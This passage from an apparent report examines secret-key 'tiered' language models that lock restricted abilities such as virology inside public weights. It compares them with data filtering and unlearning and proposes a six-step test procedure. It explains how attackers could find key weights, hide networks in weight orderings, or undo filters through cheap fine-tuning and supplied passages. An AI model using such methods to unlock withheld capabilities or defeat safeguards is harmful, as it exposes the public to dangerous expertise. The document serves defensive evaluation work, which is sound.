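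The third attack uses weight size to find the tier weights. In the biography model, the neurons named in the key tended to have smaller weights than the rest. An attacker who knew how many heads and neurons to choose, and picked the smallest, chose correctly about 54% of the time, compared with about 5% for random picks.

The same method worked less well on the model with three languages, which the researchers attribute to training with several tiers. But this run also lacked the small penalty on large tier weights that their other runs used. The missing penalty may have caused much of the weaker result, in which case adding it would be an easy fix.

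An attacker who finds the tier weights still has to work out which ones swap places. Twenty neurons can be paired in about 655 million ways, and a key for even a small model can involve thousands of neurons. However, the attacker may not need to try every combination if each correct pair gives a clue about the next.

### TrojanNet and the missing proof

People trust an encryption method because breaking it would mean solving a mathematical problem that nobody can solve, or because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Tiered Language Models have neither basis for trust. El Feghali and colleagues state that they offer no cryptographic proof and that their results on partial keys are not a formal guarantee.

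An older design comes closer to having a secret key. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, introduced TrojanNet, which hides a second network in the order of the first one's weights. They trained an image classifier on a public task with its weights in their normal order and on a secret task with the weights shuffled. A standard network that learned four tasks this way scored 93.8% on CIFAR‑10, a set of small photographs, compared with 94.5% for one trained only on CIFAR‑10. TrojanNet shuffles individual weights within each layer, while the tiered models move whole heads and neurons between layers.

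Its key can be just a few hundred bits, or a password a person can remember, because a program generates the full shuffle from what the user enters. A developer could presumably choose the swaps of a tiered model in the same way, and that key would then fit in a text message.

Guo and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some reordering of a network does well on a suspected secret task, which means no known method can solve every case in reasonable time. But the proof concerns the hardest cases, so a particular hidden network may still be easy to find. The proof is also specific to TrojanNet's way of shuffling, so it doesn't cover the tiered models.

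Finding a suitable order for the weights would not prove that someone had hidden a network, either. Guo and colleagues took a network with nothing hidden in it, which had learned a different task, and rearranged its weights to resemble those of a network trained on CIFAR‑10. The rearranged network scored 90.6% on CIFAR‑10. An inspector looking for hidden abilities would therefore raise many false alarms.

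A secret order can also fail as a defence. An attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden order in six models protected by a different scheme.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should assume any protection based on a hidden trigger is insecure until rigorous tests support it. They wrote before the tiered models appeared and had text triggers in mind, but their rebuilt version of SudoLM gives good reason for caution, because it controlled access much less well than its inventors had reported.

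One property Li and Kim would test is persistence, meaning whether the hidden behaviour survives further training. This matters in practice for an open release because people who download open models often fine-tune them. A hospital that trained its copy on its own records might also change the tier weights, and the key could then stop working for its virology laboratory. El Feghali and colleagues do not report testing persistence.

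The clearest follow-up so far is from the same group, McGill-NLP, which has published a series of tiered models with 20 million to 650 million parameters. The 70-million-parameter model has an ordinary counterpart, so outsiders can study how the performance loss in the public configuration changes with model size. Its key is in the same folder as its weights, so outsiders can also attack the lock and check their answer. Apparently no outside group had published such an attack by early December 2026.

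### Leaked keys and how to replace them

The key is fixed during training, because the restricted capability works only in the order used in training. Every approved user in a tier therefore gets the same key. If a developer approves 40 virology laboratories and the key turns up on a public forum, the developer can't tell which laboratory it came from.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists the controls a developer loses over downloaded weights, including usage limits, detection of unusual activity and the ability to update safeguards. If the key leaks, the developer also loses these controls over the restricted tier, on every copy that anyone has kept.

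A developer might try to trace leaks by adding a different set of swaps within layers to each laboratory's key, since such swaps don't affect the model's output. A careful leaker would spot them, however, because both members of each swapped pair are in the same layer. The leaker could also apply the key, save the rearranged model as an ordinary file and share that file instead of the key.

Hardware could hide the key from approved users so that they can't forward it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme in which an AI accelerator stores a secret key and acts as a licence. They designed it to protect whole models against theft and tampering, but a tiered model could use a similar arrangement. Approved users would need special chips, so a hospital that chose an open model to run on equipment it already owned would lose that advantage.

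After a leak, the developer can't issue a new key for the same file, because pretraining prepared the model for only one arrangement. Replacing the key requires another pretraining run, another round of private fine-tuning, a new public file and a new delivery to every approved user.

Reordering a tiered model's weights would probably take less work, but it would not reliably disable an old key. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to reorder the heads, neurons and other parts of OpenAI's open GPT‑OSS models without changing how they behave, in order to destroy data that someone has hidden in the order of the weights. If a developer did the same to a tiered model and published the result, the old key would point to the wrong neurons. But the neurons themselves would be unchanged, so anyone with both the old and new files could match them up and translate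 the old key into the new one.

Spare keys seem more promising. The developer could prepare several sets of tier weights during pretraining and leave some empty. If the first key leaked, the next release could put the restricted material in an unused set without repeating pretraining. This should be possible with the existing method for several tiers, but nobody has tried it.

None of these measures affects the old file, which the old key will always open. A new key protects only what the developer adds afterwards. That may be enough for a company that locks up its internal code, since much of it will be out of date in a few years. But knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous stays useful, so a single leak would do lasting harm.

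### The dispute over releasing abilities that the public cannot inspect

A developer could instead publish only the public model and give approved users an adapter. El Feghali and colleagues' main objection in principle is that withholding adapter weights goes against the spirit of open science and prevents outsiders from studying them, for example in interpretability research, which examines how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

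*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open weights reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because people outside the AI companies can fine-tune the models and examine their weights and activations. A tiered release gives researchers all of this for the public configuration, but much less for the restricted tier. Anyone can download the restricted tier's weights, but without the key they are in the wrong order, so a researcher can't run the ability they produce.

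A tiered model is open except for the part locked with a key. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, lists being able to inspect the choices made in training as a benefit of open models. In an open letter of July 2026, 235 companies warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2026). The keyed part of a tiered model has the same problem, because downloaders have to take the developer's word for what it contains and might not even learn that it exists.

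Guo and colleagues feared deliberate abuse of this. For example, an industrial spy could hide a company's secret model inside a harmless one that the company is about to publish, so that accomplices with the key can extract it. A security team that finds an unexplained group of unusually small weights now has some reason to be suspicious, but it would have less reason if developers routinely published models with locked parts.

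The danger seems small for someone who only runs the public configuration. The hidden ability does nothing until a person with the key rearranges the weights, and an intruder who could do that on a hospital's server could just as easily install a different model. The risk to the rest of society is greater, because thousands of computers might hold locked virology expertise that a single leaked key would unlock.

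This also makes it hard to say whether such a model is safe to publish. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Anthropic has said it supports "open-weights models that don’t have dangerous capabilities". A tiered model would meet that description if an evaluator tested only the public configuration, but not if they considered everything in the file. Considering everything is safer, because an attacker gets the whole file.

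The alternative is to leave the restricted knowledge out of the public weights. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports joint research in which filtering the training data was over ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Approved users could then receive the missing knowledge as an adapter or a module. A dishonest user could leak this as easily as a key, so the two designs are about equally exposed to leaks. But an attacker without an accomplice would find nothing to unlock in the filtered public file, while a tiered file would be missing only the key. Unless somebody proves that the key is hard to find, developers have little reason to accept this additional risk when the knowledge is dangerous.

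## Testing whether the tiers hold

Nobody can yet prove that a lock inside a model is secure, so a developer has to test it and decide what result is good enough. Writing down the pass conditions first helps, because after months of work almost any score can look acceptable. The percentages in this six-step procedure are examples, and a developer would choose stricter ones for virology than for a company's private code.

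| Step | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| 1. State the adversary | The developer has written down what the attacker can reach (requests, fine-tuning, the weights, part of a key) and how much data, money and time the attacker has |
| 2. Measure ordinary performance in every tier | Every tier scores within one percentage point of an ordinary model on general tests and blocks at most 0.1% of harmless requests |
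| 3. Measure the restricted capability with access on and off | With access, the model does nearly as well as one trained on everything. Without access, it does no better than one that never saw the restricted data |
| 4. Run recovery tests | At every budget up to the adversary's, the attacker gets no further with the public tier than with a model that never saw the restricted data, and neither model becomes dangerous |
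| 5. Test combinations of tiers | Every combination on offer passes steps 2 to 4, and switching on one subject doesn't improve another that is off |
| 6. Repeat after each update | The version about to go into service passes the same tests |

A hosted model that relies on classifiers still has the restricted capability, so it would fail step 4 against someone who stole the weights. If the attacker can only send requests, it is sensible to compare the model's help with what the public can already get elsewhere. Anthropic did this when it compared Fable 5.1 with the older Opus 4.8.

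### Describing the attacker

The description of the adversary determines how hard the later tests have to be. An assistant that only a company's employees can reach needs tests with reworded questions and false claims of authority, while weights released for public download also need tests that include retraining. It is unrealistic to assume that people who retrain the weights can run only a set number of training steps. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

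Good data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models with about 24,000 documents from WMDP, a benchmark that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material could be harder to collect. The description should therefore include whether the attacker already has suitable data. An attacker could get many viral protein sequences from public databases, for example, but not a company's internal code.

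### Comparing with a model that never learned the subject

If an attacker trains the public tier on virology papers and it becomes good at virology, the lock has not necessarily failed, because the knowledge may have come from the papers. To find out, the developer needs to attack the locked model and a reference model in the same way. The reference model should be the same size and trained on the same data without the restricted material. If the locked model becomes good at virology faster than the reference model, its weights probably still held some of the restricted knowledge.

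The reference model needs its own pretraining run, which few developers of large commercial models will want to pay for. They could instead build small versions of both models and check that the comparison gives the same result at several sizes, but this leaves some doubt about the full-sized model.

A damaged model may also recover slowly because it has become worse at everything. Shilov and colleagues checked for this, since their model with removable biology knowledge was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models. They repeated the attack on versions of the filtered models from earlier in training, when their general performance was equally low. Their own model still resisted the attack. Some of its biology knowledge returned quickly, which suggests that the method had removed that part only superficially, but the rest returned slowly.

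Unlearning research shows why a test without a reference can mislead. A model that fails questions after unlearning may have lost the answers or merely stopped giving them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. If unlearning has truly removed it, the final weights should be no different from what they would have been if the answer were 1949, apart from random variation in training. In the notation of information theory:

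I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, and θ and U(θ) are the weights before and after unlearning. I measures how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing the other.

Deeb and Roger estimated how much knowledge remains in a model's weights after unlearning. They collected facts that barely help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the retraining could not have taught the model the remaining facts, any accuracy beyond guessing had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

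With three unlearning methods, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never undergone unlearning, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. This test does not need a filtered reference model, but it works only for facts that don't help with one another, and nobody can divide the ability to write code into such facts.

The result was different for invented birthdays added by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the attack recovered less than 35%. Facts that a model learns late may be easier to remove, so they can make a defence look better than it is. The invented biographies in the secret-key experiments also came from fine-tuning and may be a similarly easy case.

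### What filtered models withstand

O'Brien and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, built the best-known reference models for dangerous biology. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the total. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

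They then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. UK AISI's reported advantage of more than tenfold over other defences comes from this test. The filtered models also gained no dangerous knowledge from fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal response to dangerous text. Recovery tests for an open release should therefore include harmless fine-tuning, since many honest users will do it.

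Filtering was much less effective when the user supplied the dangerous information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert alone but easy with the abstract of the right paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A developer should therefore test the public tier with the search tools and documents its users will have. O'Brien and colleagues add that the provider of a hosted model could use this weakness to serve trusted users, by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library only for them.

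A later study was less encouraging about the cost of undoing a filter. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict sequences of amino acids instead of words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but hardly affected their predictions for others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at the price they assumed.

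Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in the 6.9-billion-parameter language model would cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had the data. That model can still be called resistant, because O'Brien and colleagues were comparing it with much weaker defences, which fail after a few hundred steps or fewer. But since the computing is so cheap, how well filtering protects a subject depends largely on how hard the missing data is to get.

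### How the budget changes the verdict

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to undo, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models on filtered text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring a model's prediction error on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model.

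| Parameters | Filtering whole documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering documents, then unlearning | Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

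For the largest model, every method would pass a test that allowed the attacker 50,000 tokens. Only suppression would pass at half a million tokens, the size of the sample Roland and colleagues used to test GRAM, and every method would fail at five million. Suppression is 20 times as resistant as filtering, but an attacker can still undo it with 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

A developer should publish results at several attack budgets, including one large enough to break the defence, because a test that stops while the defence still holds shows only that it breaks at a higher budget. The attacker's settings also matter. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest against each model, which is fairer than using the same settings for all of them.

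The unlearning column may make unlearning look better than it is, because the researchers applied it to a model that was already filtered. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared unlearning and filtering as alternatives. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, and undoing the removal of single tokens took 13 times as many.

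Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less recovery training as a share of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger protein models needed more. Until somebody explains the difference, a developer should repeat the recovery test on the model it plans to release.

Passing the comparison in step 4 shows only that the lock protects at least as well as leaving the data out. Leaving the data out may still not be safe enough, so the step also requires that neither model becomes dangerous.

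### How much 50 attempts can show

Tests against human attackers or long simulated operations are expensive, so they often include few attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that 50 in a row fail is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, so seeing no successes in 50 attempts rules out only success rates above about 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

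This table shows the results Anthropic reported for its public, Defense Access and Red Team Access safeguards. The ranges in the last two rows come from the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples.

| Successes in 50 attempts | Observed rate | Plausible true rate, if attempts are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Up to 5.8% |
| 4 | 8% | 3% to 19% |
| 34 | 68% | 54% to 79% |

Anthropic's attempts were not independent, because the model tried each of ten challenges five times. If a challenge depends on a technique the safeguards always catch, the second to fifth attempts add almost nothing to what the first one showed. Statisticians estimate how many independent attempts such a test is worth with this formula:

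n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*n* is 50, and *m* is the five attempts per challenge. ρ is 0 if attempts at the same challenge are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if attempts at the same challenge always have the same result. If ρ is 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 17 independent attempts, and if none succeed, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 16%. If ρ is 1, the test is equivalent to ten independent attempts, and the limit rises to 26%.

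The 5.8% limit still holds for the model's success rate on those ten challenges. But a provider wants to know about attacks in general, so it would learn more from trying 50 different challenges once each. To show that the true rate is below 1%, it would need 299 independent attempts without a success.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because a determined attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The pass condition should account for how many attempts an attacker can make before the provider notices and closes the account. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can make unlimited attempts.

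### Mistakes that average scores hide

An average can mislead when filtering affects some subjects much more than others. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their largest protein model's predictions of the effects of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements. Filtering lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124, a substantial loss. Most of this came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342. For the influenza family it fell by only 0.018. A developer who looked only at the average might think the filter had protected against misuse involving influenza, when it had hardly worsened the model's predictions for that family. Step 3 should therefore set a separate pass condition for each subject that matters.

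Mistakes in labelling can affect both the training data and the test. If a classifier misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as usual. With the suppression method, if the classifier wrongly marks a harmless document as restricted, training may actively make the model worse at the material it contains. Glarou and Jaggi used the same classifier to sort some of their test documents, so the test may miss the same kinds of material as the filter. A developer can reduce this risk by having experts choose test material without using the classifier.

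Training on permitted material may also restore part of a restricted skill. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered three-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which their filter had allowed. This closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the unfiltered model without fine-tuning in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. On another 16 sets of viral measurements, it closed 33%. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Recovery tests should therefore include an attacker who has only permitted data.

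Wybitul's decomposition attacks raise the same problem for a hosted model. Testers should score what someone could do with all the answers together, even if each answer looks harmless.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the biology questions in WMDP, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biology to pick up clues in the questions.

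Question-and-answer tests may also miss knowledge that a model uses while carrying out a task. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, criticises methods that change the weights for relying on the assumption that such tests are enough to show what knowledge remains. If the public tier can run programs or search the web, testers should give it whole tasks as well as questions.

Prediction error is an even less direct measure of practical ability. In the experiments on medicine, 100,000 tokens were enough to bring the largest filtered model's error down to the unfiltered level. That much text, about the length of a novel, is unlikely to contain much of medicine, so the model may mainly have learned how medical papers are written. A low error after an attack is therefore a warning, but it doesn't show that the model can give practical help. A high error can also mislead, because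 a model that is bad at imitating papers may still give useful advice.

Stand-in subjects cause a similar problem. El Feghali and colleagues used Spanish, instruction following and invented facts because their models were too small for tests of sensitive abilities. Spanish is a good first check that a lock has any effect, since a model trained on English has little Spanish to begin with. Medicine is a better stand-in for virology because it overlaps with ordinary biology. In the largest model with suppression, the error on biology questions rose more than the error on general ones. A developer could use a harmless subject that overlaps heavily with ordinary knowledge for early experiments, but the final test has to cover the real capability, with experts judging the answers.

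### Combining tiers and repeating the tests

Good results with one subject switched on don't guarantee good results with several, as Roland and colleagues found with adapters. A provider with four subjects can test all 16 combinations, but one with 20 subjects would have over a million, so it should offer only the combinations it has tested.

Testers should also combine attacks, because every defence failed against fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They should also let two approved users with different permissions pool the answers they receive. The provider may be unable to prevent this, but it should know what the two users could do together before it gives both access.

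The provider has to test again when the product changes. Even training unrelated to a restricted subject can weaken a lock, so the provider should repeat the whole procedure after any change to the weights. If only a classifier has changed, it can skip the recovery tests on the weights, but it should repeat the tests of ordinary performance and of attacks through requests. It should also test a new search tool, which may supply information the model lacks. Reusing some old attacks lets the provider compare versions, and adding new ones stops developers from tuning the safeguards to a familiar list.

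### Which tier an evaluator should judge

Developers of hosted models already assess more than the public tier. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT‑6 Astra and Anthropic's assessment of the model underneath Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both cover abilities that the public tier blocks. This is sensible, because a rating of the public tier alone would not show what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

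Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. It does not specify whether the evaluation must cover a locked tier in a released file. The most natural reading is that "the model" includes everything in the file, since the provider has published all of it.

Evaluators should judge how much harm a file could do by its highest tier, and how likely that harm is by the evidence for the lock. Judging a file by its highest tier alone could leave developers with no reason to build a good lock. When the evidence for the lock also counts, a strong lock can make a release more acceptable, but only if it has passed recovery tests.

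The distinction also matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers would accept resistance to many kinds of tampering as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The developer of a filtered model can try to make that argument, but when a file contains the ability behind a secret key, its developer has to argue instead that attackers won't find the key and that no approved user will leak it.
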